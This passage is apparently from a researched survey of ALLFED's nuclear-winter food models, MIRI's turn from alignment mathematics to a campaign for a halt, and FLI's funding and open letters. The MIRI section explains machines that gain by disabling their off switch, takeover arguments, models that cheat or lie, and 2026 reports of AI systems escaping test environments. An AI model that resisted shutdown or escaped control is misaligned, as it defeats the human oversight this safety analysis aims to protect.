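| People fed before animals and biofuel plants | 294 | 1,071 | 4.1 billion |
| All the resilient foods together | 357 | 1,428 | 5.4 billion |

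More than half of the improvement comes from using ordinary food more carefully. Each resilient food, when added on its own at the end, feeds only another 2 to 6 per cent of people. Resilient foods also come too late for some countries. Nigeria has a late harvest and small food stocks, so in the model many Nigerians starve in the first six months, before much of the new food exists.

Trade changes the result more than any single food. Without trade or resilient foods, the other measures meet 51 per cent of the world's needs. Trade alone adds 18 percentage points and resilient foods alone add 17, but together they add 58, which brings the total to 109 per cent, enough for everyone. A country with gas or forests can make far more food than its people need, but the surplus is useful only if it can be traded. With trade, relocated crops add about 350 kilocalories per person, almost as much as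 all the resilient foods add without it.

Trade is the condition least likely to hold, since countries have banned food exports in much smaller crises. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (2025), Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues modelled the trade network and found that many countries would lose 50 to 100 per cent of their food imports after a severe loss of sunlight. Rivers and colleagues argue that a country is more likely to keep exporting if it knows it can produce enough for itself, so preparing the new foods would also protect trade. That is plausible, though a frightened government might keep its surplus in case the next year is worse.

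The model leaves out fighting, bank failures, frozen water pipes and fertiliser shortages, and Rivers and colleagues call it a best case. Eleven of the twelve authors gave the alliance as their affiliation. The model's most useful result is probably the order of the measures, which suggests that a government should arrange rationing and trade agreements before turning to bacteria.

### The comparison with AI safety

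Research and planning cost little compared with the disaster. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022), Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues asked whether donors should prefer them to AI safety, the top priority of many people in the field. Their model draws each uncertain input at random from a range, thousands of times, and counts how often each option is more cost-effective. One version uses Denkenberger's inputs, and the other uses those of Anders Sandberg, who was then at the Future of Humanity Institute.

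| Input | Denkenberger's range | Sandberg's range |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research and planning | $26–190 million | $10–100 million |
| Years for which it stays useful | 5–50 | 30–150 |
| Yearly chance of a full-scale US–Russian nuclear war | 0.006–2% | 0.02–1.5% |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential that the war destroys | 1–90% | 5–10% |
| Share of that loss that preparation prevents | 3–90% | 10–50% |

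The core of the calculation is a multiplication. With a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of war and rounded middle values for Denkenberger's other inputs, preparation saves

0.005 × 16 years × 0.10 × 0.16 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 per cent of humanity's potential, for about $70 million. Extinction would destroy all of that potential, so the same money spent on AI safety is the better purchase only if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.13 percentage points.

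The version with Denkenberger's inputs, which also used a survey of researchers, gives about a 98 per cent chance that the next dollar does more good when spent on resilient foods. That chance falls to 84 per cent after $100 million of spending. Sandberg's version gives similar or higher figures. Denkenberger and colleagues describe the result as robust, because reversing it would require pessimistic values for three to five of the most important inputs at once.

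It would take less than that suggests, because the inputs are not independent. Someone who thinks that cities would produce little soot should lower their estimates of both the damage to humanity's future and the share of it that food could prevent, since most of the remaining damage would come from the bombs.

The chance of war has the widest range in the table, but the comparison with AI depends most on how much of the long-term future a famine would destroy. If the survivors rebuild within a few centuries, the loss is close to zero to a longtermist, even after billions of deaths, and AI safety is easily the better use of money. If a famine would destroy 1 per cent of the long-term future, the gain in the example falls from 0.13 to 0.013 per cent, and at 90 per cent it rises to about 1.2 per cent. Civilisation has never collapsed worldwide, so these numbers can't be checked against past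 cases. Denkenberger and colleagues concede that such model uncertainty greatly reduces their confidence.

They also have an interest in the answer, since two of the four, Denkenberger and Ross Tieman, worked for the alliance, which ran the survey. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had the paper evaluated, and Denkenberger and colleagues (2023) published a response. In a sister paper, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, the same four write that AI safety is more important overall and should get more money in total, so their claim is only about where the next dollar should go.

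The case for spending something on resilient foods doesn't need the long-term future at all. Suppose that $70 million of planning has just one chance in a hundred of working as Rivers and colleagues hope, and so of feeding another 17 per cent of humanity after a war. With an 8 per cent chance of war over 16 years, it saves

8 billion × 0.17 × 0.01 × 0.08 ≈ 1.1 million

lives on average, at about $65 each. If only one war in ten produced that much soot, the price would be $650, still well below the several thousand dollars that the best global health charities need to save a life.

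### Plans, pilots and money

The alliance has mostly produced documents so far. ALLFED (2023) listed reports for the United States, Australia and Argentina on what national plans for a loss of sunlight should contain. In *ALLFED emergency appeal* (2025), Denkenberger said it had helped the governments of Britain and Argentina and the Swedish presidency of the Nordic Council prepare for such shocks. In November 2025 it added work with federal bodies in Australia, a policy circular on cooperation with Southeast Asia, and an engagement in Brazil. In New Zealand, which suffers less than most countries in Xia's model, the researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have argued for a national plan.

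These are the alliance's descriptions of its own work, and they don't show what any government did differently. No government appears to have adopted the proposals to the point of having a list of paper mills to convert, a reserve of seed for cold weather, or an agreement with its neighbours to keep trading food. The American survival strategy, which must by law cover food, would be an obvious place for such measures if officials finish it.

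The cost model includes estimates of how much of the long-term damage from a nuclear war the alliance's work up to 2022 would prevent. Denkenberger's range is 0.01 to 20 per cent, and Sandberg's is 0.1 to 1 per cent. Denkenberger's upper figure is hard to believe, because no government had adopted the alliance's plans. A smaller effect is possible, because somebody might look up the papers in a crisis.

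A lack of money has held up ALLFED's pilot projects. According to *Resilient foods*, ALLFED has assessed options for pilots in suitable countries, but in November 2025 the growth chamber and the field pilot were still on its list of things it would do with more funding. ALLFED UK (2025), a separate British charity, reported that it was waiting for funding before starting any activities.

The shortage became serious at the end of 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had provided most of the alliance's money for years, told it to expect far less because the fund was moving towards AI safety. Denkenberger appealed for $800,000 during 2025 to avoid halving the budget. By November the alliance had halved its programmes and team anyway, and it needed about $400,000 more than it expected from major funders to keep its core staff and main projects for another year. Open Philanthropy has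 never given it a grant. The donors most likely to accept a cost-effectiveness argument had therefore seen the model and mostly funded the option it ranked second.

### Whether food plans make war more thinkable

The prospect of nuclear winter may discourage war. In Xia's worst case, the United States, Russia and China each lose about 99 per cent of their food calories in the second year. A country that launched a successful first strike and suffered no retaliation would still starve. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* calls this self-assured destruction. If a government believes it can feed its people on seaweed and bacteria, it loses one reason for restraint. Critics of fallout shelters made much the same objection during the Cold War.

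Denkenberger and colleagues include this effect in their model as "moral hazard". Denkenberger's inputs reduce the benefit of preparation by 1 to 10 per cent, and Sandberg's by 0.1 to 1 per cent. Both estimates are small, presumably because a leader who is willing to lose his country's largest cities is unlikely to be deterred by the prospect of food shortages the following year.

In the budget above, the worst war kills about 360 million people directly and, without resilient foods or trade, another 3.9 billion by famine. If the foods work, famine deaths fall to 2.6 billion and total deaths fall from about 4.3 billion to 2.9 billion. By this rough estimate, the plan saves lives on average unless it makes war at least 47 per cent more likely, which is hard to imagine.

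But the margin shrinks quickly if the plan probably won't work. With a one in ten chance of success, a 3 per cent increase in the likelihood of war would cancel the benefit. The danger is a plan that leaders trust but nobody has tested, which is a good argument for paying for the pilots. Governments can also avoid much of the problem by preparing openly for volcanic eruptions and crop diseases, since the same foods would help and deterrence plays no part in either.

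## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, from research to a campaign for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the donors Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. A few years later it turned to making such a system safe, and worked on that for most of two decades, largely through mathematics. It now believes that nobody will solve the problem in time. Since 2023 it has concentrated on persuading governments and the public to accept a worldwide halt, which only governments could enforce, but no government has adopted the proposal.

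### The mathematics of a safe machine

The founders assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky gave up this assumption after looking closely at how to make an AI benevolent, and the institute changed direction around 2003. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built a community of people who took the problem seriously. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with money from the investor Peter Thiel. In 2013 it took its present name and made research its main work.

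The researchers wanted to know what a safe design would look like even in theory. According to *MIRI*, an old profile on a donation site, the institute preferred precisely specified decision procedures to impressive programs that nobody understood. One problem it studied was that a machine may have a reason to disable its off switch. For example, a machine might score 100 points if it keeps working and none if someone switches it off, with a 10 per cent chance of being switched off. Leaving the switch alone is worth 90 points on average and disabling it is worth 100, so the machine disables it.

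The obvious repair is to award 100 points for being switched off as well. The machine then has no reason to disable the switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to build one into the machines it designs. If being switched off earns more than 100 points, the machine will try to get itself switched off. In 2015 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues analysed several such repairs and found none that met all their requirements.

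Jessica Taylor, another researcher at the institute, proposed in 2016 that a machine should not look for the best plan at all. It would consider the plans a person might plausibly choose, rank them by score, and pick one at random from the top 1 per cent. If one in a million of the plausible plans is catastrophic, the chance of picking a catastrophic one is at most

(1 / 1,000,000) / 0.01 = 1 / 10,000

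This limits the danger but also the benefit. Choosing from only the top 0.01 per cent gives better plans but raises the maximum risk to one in a hundred, and a machine that makes thousands of decisions takes that risk each time.

The institute also worked out how an ideal reasoner could assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet, though the method is far too slow to use. These were real results, and some appeared in good journals, but engineers could not use them to control an actual system. Meanwhile, companies were making rapid progress with deep learning, in which a program's behaviour emerges from training on huge amounts of data. This produced the sort of opaque system the institute had hoped to avoid.

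In 2017 MIRI started a second programme that involved much more engineering, and published little about it. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the programme had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. The institute found no better plan in the next two years. Then GPT-4 turned out more capable than some of the staff had expected, and in late 2023 the median estimate among the institute's researchers was nine years until AI could match people in general. MIRI (2024) concluded that work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

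In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI (2024) said in its newsletter that it had become relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* sets out the goal of convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

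One member of the institute dissented on record, arguing that it was still best at research and that technical evidence would persuade officials better than philosophical arguments. The failure of the two programmes is little evidence about whether other approaches to alignment will work, since most of the field now experiments on the deep learning systems that MIRI set aside in its early work. MIRI is pessimistic more broadly because it thinks these experiments mostly avoid the hard part of the problem.

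### The argument for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares, who is now MIRI's president, made their case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument depends on six premises:

1. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and could succeed with methods like today's.
2. These methods grow a system rather than design it, so its makers cannot choose its goals.
3. The goals it ends up with will almost certainly leave no place for human welfare.
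4. Whatever those goals are, taking control of the resources people depend on will help to achieve them.
5. A superintelligence could take control, and people could not stop it.
6. People will not survive the first serious failure, so they cannot learn from it.

If all six are true, nobody should build such a system, and a ban in one country would not be enough, because a company in any other country could still build one and kill everyone.

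Sceptics of the first premise doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, and nobody can prove that they will. In the institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reply that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, which they see as a reason to stop early. They also cite forecasters whose median dates for AI taking over AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

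The second and third premises are the most disputed. Training does shape a system's goals, even if indirectly. Most chatbots usually follow instructions and refuse to help with obvious crimes, and because they learn from human writing, they may also pick up human values. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still talk models out of their safeguards, and that models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. Soares told the Brazilian magazine Exame that AI systems absorb any behaviour that helps them solve problems, including hoarding resources and cheating. He said in Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026) that today's systems are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity.

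Those examples show that developers do not fully control what they build. The claim that a more capable system will almost certainly care nothing for people goes much further, and no experiment on current models can settle it. Someone who expects training to work roughly as intended, with faults that shrink as methods improve, can accept every example and still reject the third premise.

A common reply to the fourth premise is that space contains so many resources that a superintelligence could leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky answered it in an essay that MIRI promoted in its newsletter. He compared the Earth's share of the Sun's light, about one part in 2.2 billion, to $77 out of a $170 billion fortune. A billionaire would hardly notice losing $77, but he will not give it to a stranger unless he wants to. This answers the argument that a superintelligence would spare the Earth just because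 doing so would take few of its resources. It does not rule out a system that cares about people very slightly, which might be enough for it to spare them when so little is required.

One objection to the fifth premise is that a computer program depends on people for electricity and chips, and another is that defenders would have AI systems too. Scher and colleagues respond that some technologies favour the attacker, possibly including biological weapons, and that even where defence wins eventually, there may be a dangerous period before it catches up. Soares does not claim to know how a takeover would happen. This is reasonable up to a point, since anyone can predict that a chess champion will beat a beginner without predicting the moves. But chess has fixed rules and thousands of recorded games, whereas no one has observed a superintelligence.

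AI companies mostly dispute the sixth premise. They expect to learn from smaller failures, and hope to have early AI systems do much of the research on aligning later ones. Scher and colleagues think this might work if companies were far more careful than they are now, but they worry that any system capable of solving the problem may already be too dangerous to trust.

Someone could find each of the six premises likely and still doubt the book's title. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. Soares told Exame to read the title the way one reads "if our bus goes over that cliff, we will die". A tree might catch the bus, he said, but it is sensible to stop before discussing the odds.

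The case for a halt therefore rests on a comparison of risks, which should include the harm from delay. About 60 million people die each year. If, for illustration, a superintelligence that went well would prevent a quarter of these deaths, a 20-year delay would mean 300 million deaths it could have prevented. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so on these figures a halt saves lives on average if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 4 percentage points. Scher and colleagues call even a 10 per cent risk unacceptable. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of AI researchers put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more.

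The calculation assumes that a halt would lower the risk and not just postpone it, so it matters what people would do with the time. Yudkowsky and Soares do not think humanity should attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would rather humanity first found ways to make people smarter, for example by copying human minds into computers, and left alignment to those people. Many others who support a pause find this less realistic than ordinary alignment research.

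### What the draft agreement would limit

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its central rules would limit training, in which a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. The proposal measures training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
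| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers report it in advance, use only approved techniques and accept monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster with the power of more than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

The agreement's upper limit on training compute is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition would encourage specialised systems such as software for self-driving cars.

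The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second. If a hidden cluster of 16 runs at half that speed, reaching the upper limit takes

10²⁴ / (16 × 0.5 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 126 million seconds

or about four years. The same cluster would reach the lower limit in 15 days, so small secret projects could get past the reporting rule but would struggle to break the ban.

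Better algorithms would undermine this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years 16 chips could do what 432 do today. The agreement therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable or make violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned work, few enough for governments to track through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

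Governments would begin verification by finding the chips that already exist, using sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption and inspections. They would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies make them. Owners would move large clusters into monitored buildings, where inspectors would have constant physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips. The United States and China could each run their own checks, because neither would take the other's word.

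The two countries would at first be the only members of an executive council, and each would have a veto. A technical body would manage the details, and in an emergency its head could immediately tighten a limit for up to 30 days. The coalition would treat any unauthorised project above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so it would not have to prove intent. Its response would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. Countries outside the agreement would get no AI chips.

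Yudkowsky was blunter in *TIME*, where he wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A member of MIRI's staff later called the wording a mistake, but the problem of enforcement remains. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which the drafters took as a model, has not stopped India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from building bombs, but is still widely considered a success. An agreement on superintelligence would fail completely if one project built it. If evasion had a 1 per cent chance of success each year, the chance of at least one success in 30 years would be about 26 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰).

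Critics also fear that officials who track chips and researchers could abuse their powers. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but think the present course is worse, because it could leave a handful of people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. Their reply is most persuasive to people who already expect superintelligence soon, since anyone else would be accepting certain surveillance for a speculative benefit.

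Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that their plan would be sufficient if governments adopted it then. Delay would weaken the plan, because it mainly limits training and would leave existing models in use. If companies had already trained a dangerous model, inspectors would also have to control how people run it, which is far more intrusive. They concede that the political will for a full agreement does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

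### What the campaign has reached

The book came out in September 2025 and reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI (2026) acknowledged in its newsletter that the book might not have made the list without help from MIRI's supporters. There seems to be no public sales figure. Some critics called the book essential reading and others dismissed it. Its unusually varied endorsers included the economist Ben Bernanke, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. By June 2026 it was out in seven languages other than English. In its appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) said that interviews with the two authors had drawn millions of views, but that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned.

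MIRI's staff have also reached legislators. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive, submitted a written statement (Bourgon 2023) to a US Senate forum on AI. At the forum, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked the guests for their probability of doom. Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in late 2025, as Stewart (2025) reported in the institute's newsletter. Several members of Congress, whom MIRI has not named, told the institute that the book had affected their thinking.

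Senator Bernie Sanders, one of the institute's most sympathetic listeners, held an online forum on the threat from AI in April 2026 and called for international cooperation. He also said, two and a half years after Schumer's forum, that there had been "no serious discussion about this existential threat" in the Senate, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026).

Polls show that many people are uneasy about AI, but not mainly for MIRI's reasons. Kiến Thức's *Cựu kỹ sư Google cảnh báo AI có thể diệt vong nhân loại*, a Vietnamese news report on an interview with Soares, repeats a figure of 64 per cent for the share of American adults who think AI is developing too fast. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships (Philadelphia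 Inquirer, 2026). MIRI seems to have taken this into account in AI StopWatch, the daily news service it launched in 2026, which also covers jobs and privacy in the hope that readers who come for those subjects will pay attention to the rest of its coverage.

The public debate changed a great deal during 2026, when AI systems broke out of test environments and the heads of some AI companies called for a slower pace. In a post that autumn, MIRI itself linked the new interest to these events and to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic. The book may have prepared people to take the incidents seriously, but officials would have been alarmed anyway.

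In a long interview published on 21 October 2026, Soares told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, that the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade was more than 50 per cent. He urged governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems but leave researchers free to work on narrower tools for purposes such as cancer research. The press focused mostly on his pension. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* suggests that he had stopped saving recently, but Soares told Thompson that he had not paid into his pension for a decade. His extinction estimate is a personal judgement, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, puts the chance that AI will end humanity at zero.

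MIRI spends little compared with AI companies. It expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025 and planned for about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, which is now mostly on governance. At the end of 2025, about seven people worked full-time on communications, including Soares and Yudkowsky. If MIRI uses the spending test for American charities, it can spend up to $550,000 a year on lobbying with a budget of $8 million. Books and interviews that do not ask people to support a particular bill generally don't count towards that limit.

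MIRI raised money more easily than ALLFED did. In December 2025 it raised $1.8 million from about 350 donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was then cutting its support for food research, added $1.6 million. Together, these came to a little over half of MIRI's $6 million target. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). These gifts roughly tripled its reserves.

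### Whether the warnings sped up AI

MIRI's critics, and some of its friends, say its early warnings helped start the AI race it now wants to stop. The evidence is strongest for DeepMind. Its co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010 and used the occasion to meet Thiel, who became the company's first major investor. Jaan Tallinn, whose concern about AI came largely from reading Yudkowsky, also invested. At the time, few investors would consider a company that aimed at human-level AI, so these introductions probably mattered.

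MIRI's connection to OpenAI is through its ideas. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May he told Elon Musk, in an email released years later in a lawsuit, that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI and that someone other than Google should do it first. They launched OpenAI in December. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI, had helped DeepMind get funded, and had done more than anyone else to speed up human-level AI. Altman was needling a prominent critic of his company, so his account is not neutral, but he was in a position to know why he had started it.

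Fear also drew in people who wanted to make the technology safer. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a pipeline of talent from the AI safety movement into AI companies, universities, think tanks and government. Safety work can make a company's products more useful as well as less dangerous, and a respected safety team helps the company hire.

It is much harder to say how much all this sped up AI development. Google had its own deep learning team by 2011, and the image-recognition results that convinced the industry in 2012 that deep learning worked came from the University of Toronto. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it was worth about two years of ordinary progress. Without DeepMind and OpenAI, other companies would probably have built similar systems some years later.

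The charge is most damaging if MIRI is right about the danger. The institute believes that alignment may take decades and that every year counts, so losing a few years matters more to it than to someone who expects AI to go well. Yudkowsky has blamed Musk for OpenAI, writing that its launch destroyed the emerging cooperation among AI developers and badly hurt humanity's chances. But OpenAI's founders had taken the danger seriously, as he wanted people to, and concluded that they should build the technology themselves.

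## The Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American non-profit that works mainly on the dangers of advanced AI. Jaan Tallinn, Meia Chita-Tegmark, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre founded it in the Boston area in 2014. Its headquarters are now in Campbell, California. FLI funds other people's research, organises open letters and lobbies governments, and its budget is more than six times MIRI's. Its requests have ranged from more safety research to a ban on superintelligence, and companies or governments would have to carry out almost all of them.

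### Musk's money and the first grants

In January 2015, Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial (Galef 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*). The donation funded what FLI calls the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. FLI planned to award about $6 million in the first round, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000.

Nearly 300 applicants sought funding from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial artificial intelligence*. FLI awarded nearly $7 million to 37 projects. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $1.5 million for a centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run together, and $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control".

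The number of applicants suggests that many academics were willing to work on the subject if someone paid them, though some would probably have done similar work anyway under another name. Open Philanthropy was also starting to fund AI safety, and made its first large grant to the Oxford institute two years later. The programme may therefore have sped up the field by a couple of years rather than created it, which is still a good result for $7 million.

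### A fortune in Shiba Inu coins

FLI became rich in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, gave it a large quantity of another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu. Fortune (2021) reported that Shiba Inu's anonymous founder, who goes by Ryoshi, said he had given Buterin half of all the coins in existence and that the currency would survive as long as Buterin did not sell them.

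Such a gift is hard to value because the market price holds only for small sales. In May 2021 Buterin gave about 10 per cent of the available Shiba Inu coins to a COVID-19 relief fund in India. The price then fell by 33 per cent, which reduced the total value of the coins from roughly $11.4 billion to $7.6 billion and the fund's share, on paper, from about $1.1 billion to $760 million.

The figures for FLI's share vary for the same reason. The highest, $1 billion, is in the headline of a March 2026 MEXC news report about Buterin's gift. The usual figure for FLI's 2021 endowment is $665.8 million. Buterin had expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for the coins, but it sold them for about $500 million.

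The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 and 2023 and its audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 show where some of the money went.

| Millions of dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of the year | 537.1 | 11.6 | 5.1 |
| Income | 4.4 | 5.1 | 45.4 |
| Grants to other charities | 372.7 | 9.9 | 26.7 |
| Own programmes and administration | 6.3 | 6.5 | 19.5 |
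| Gain or loss on investments | −150.8 | +0.9 | 0 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | 11.6 | 1.2 | 4.3 |

In 2022 FLI lost 28 per cent of its starting assets on investments and gave away $372.7 million, most of what remained. Its accounts don't list the recipients, but FLI probably moved much of the money to related organisations. In 2025 it received $45.2 million, 99 per cent of its income, from the Lightcone Foundation, a charity whose board includes FLI's executive director. FLI's other donors gave about $37,000 in total.

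FLI describes the arrangement differently in *Finances*, saying that "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the gap between its income and its spending. It seems to be funding itself from Buterin's gift through a sister charity, and outsiders cannot tell from these accounts how much is left. FLI refuses money from governments and AI companies, including Musk's, and says that Buterin has no say in its decisions.

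The Future of Life Institute (FLI) increased its spending from about $17 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025. More than half of the 2025 total went on grants, and $5.8 million went on media and outreach. An earlier grant paid for the Cambridge centre's director. If FLI uses the spending test for American charities, it can spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying.

### Six public statements

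FLI organised all of these except the statement of May 2023, which came from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco.

| Statement | Demand | Some of the signatories | Signatures | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research priorities, January 2015 | "Expanded research" to make AI "robust and beneficial" | DeepMind's founders, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Musk | 11,251 | Musk's gift and the first grants |
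| Autonomous weapons, July 2015 | "A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" | AI and robotics researchers, including Demis Hassabis | 34,378 | No treaty with such a ban |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | 23 principles for research, ethics and long-term risks | Researchers and other supporters | 5,720 | A supportive resolution in California |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | That all laboratories "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Musk, Steve Wozniak | 31,810 | No laboratory paused |
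| Extinction statement, May 2023 | That reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" | Sam Altman, Hassabis, Dario Amodei, Hinton, Bengio | Hundreds | A British summit on AI safety that November |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | "A prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it | Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry | 134,015 | No government has adopted it |

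The Future of Life Institute's letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) didn't ask researchers to give anything up, and a wide range of people signed it. Besides the names in the table, they included Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. FLI announced the letter on 11 January and Musk's gift eleven days later. Musk had signed too, so the letter may have helped persuade him, or he may already have been planning to give.

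The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) covered weapons that choose and attack targets without a person's decision, such as armed quadcopters that hunt people who match a description. The signatories feared that such weapons would become as cheap and common as the Kalashnikov rifle, because they need no rare materials. No ban on such weapons exists. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their systems, but reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. These reversals don't necessarily conflict with the letter, since a company can sell to an army without building a weapon that picks its own targets.

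The Future of Life Institute (FLI) drew up the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) with the participants in a conference in California. Small groups revised a draft, FLI surveyed everyone present on each version of each principle, and a principle stayed on the list only if at least 90 per cent supported it. Such a high threshold favours wording that few people could reject. One principle is that teams should cooperate to avoid "corner-cutting on safety standards", but it does not specify who decides what counts as corner-cutting. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* records a resolution that supports the principles as guiding values but does not oblige anyone to follow them.

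The signature counts are a poor measure of expert opinion. When the weapons letter had 20,171 signatures, only 2,981, about 15 per cent, came from AI or robotics researchers, according to Future of Life Institute (2015) figures in a copy of the letter on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots website. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that the superintelligence statement had just over 700 signatories at its launch. The statement's site, *Statement on Superintelligence*, later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from another group's petition, and FLI's main site now gives 134,015.

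### Why the heads of AI companies signed one sentence

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of the three leading AI companies in 2023, did not sign the pause letter. Two months later, all three signed the extinction statement. The one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, initiated it.

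The pause letter would have stopped these companies' most valuable work. The extinction statement required nothing of them, although it seems more alarming because the pause letter doesn't mention extinction. The statement set no deadline or threshold and named no body that had to act, so a chief executive could sign it and still order more chips.

The companies also had a reason to refuse a pause even if they wanted one, because a company that stopped alone would lose customers and staff to its rivals while the technology advanced anyway. Companies that screen DNA orders face the same problem, and the usual solution is a rule that applies to everyone. Signing a general statement was an easy way to ask for such a rule, or at least to look responsible while governments considered one. Critics suspected that the companies talked about extinction to make their products sound powerful and to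 encourage rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

The vagueness also helped the organisers, because a more detailed text would have lost the signatures of some of the people building the technology. Those signatures gave the text most of its value. Before May 2023, a politician could dismiss the danger as a fantasy of people who knew little about the technology, and that became harder once the people building it had signed. But the vagueness also means that nobody can hold the signatories to anything.

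Musk is a partial exception, because he signed the pause letter while setting up his own AI company. But his company had nothing to pause at the time, and a six-month halt would have helped it catch up.

### What the pause letter achieved

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), FLI and the other signatories asked laboratories to use a six-month pause to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Neither the pause nor the moratorium happened. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) notes that Silicon Valley did not heed the call.

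The threshold was a weak point. Nobody can be sure how powerful a system will be before training it, and the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023) that it meant models "larger than GPT-4". But OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so outsiders could not have checked who was complying.

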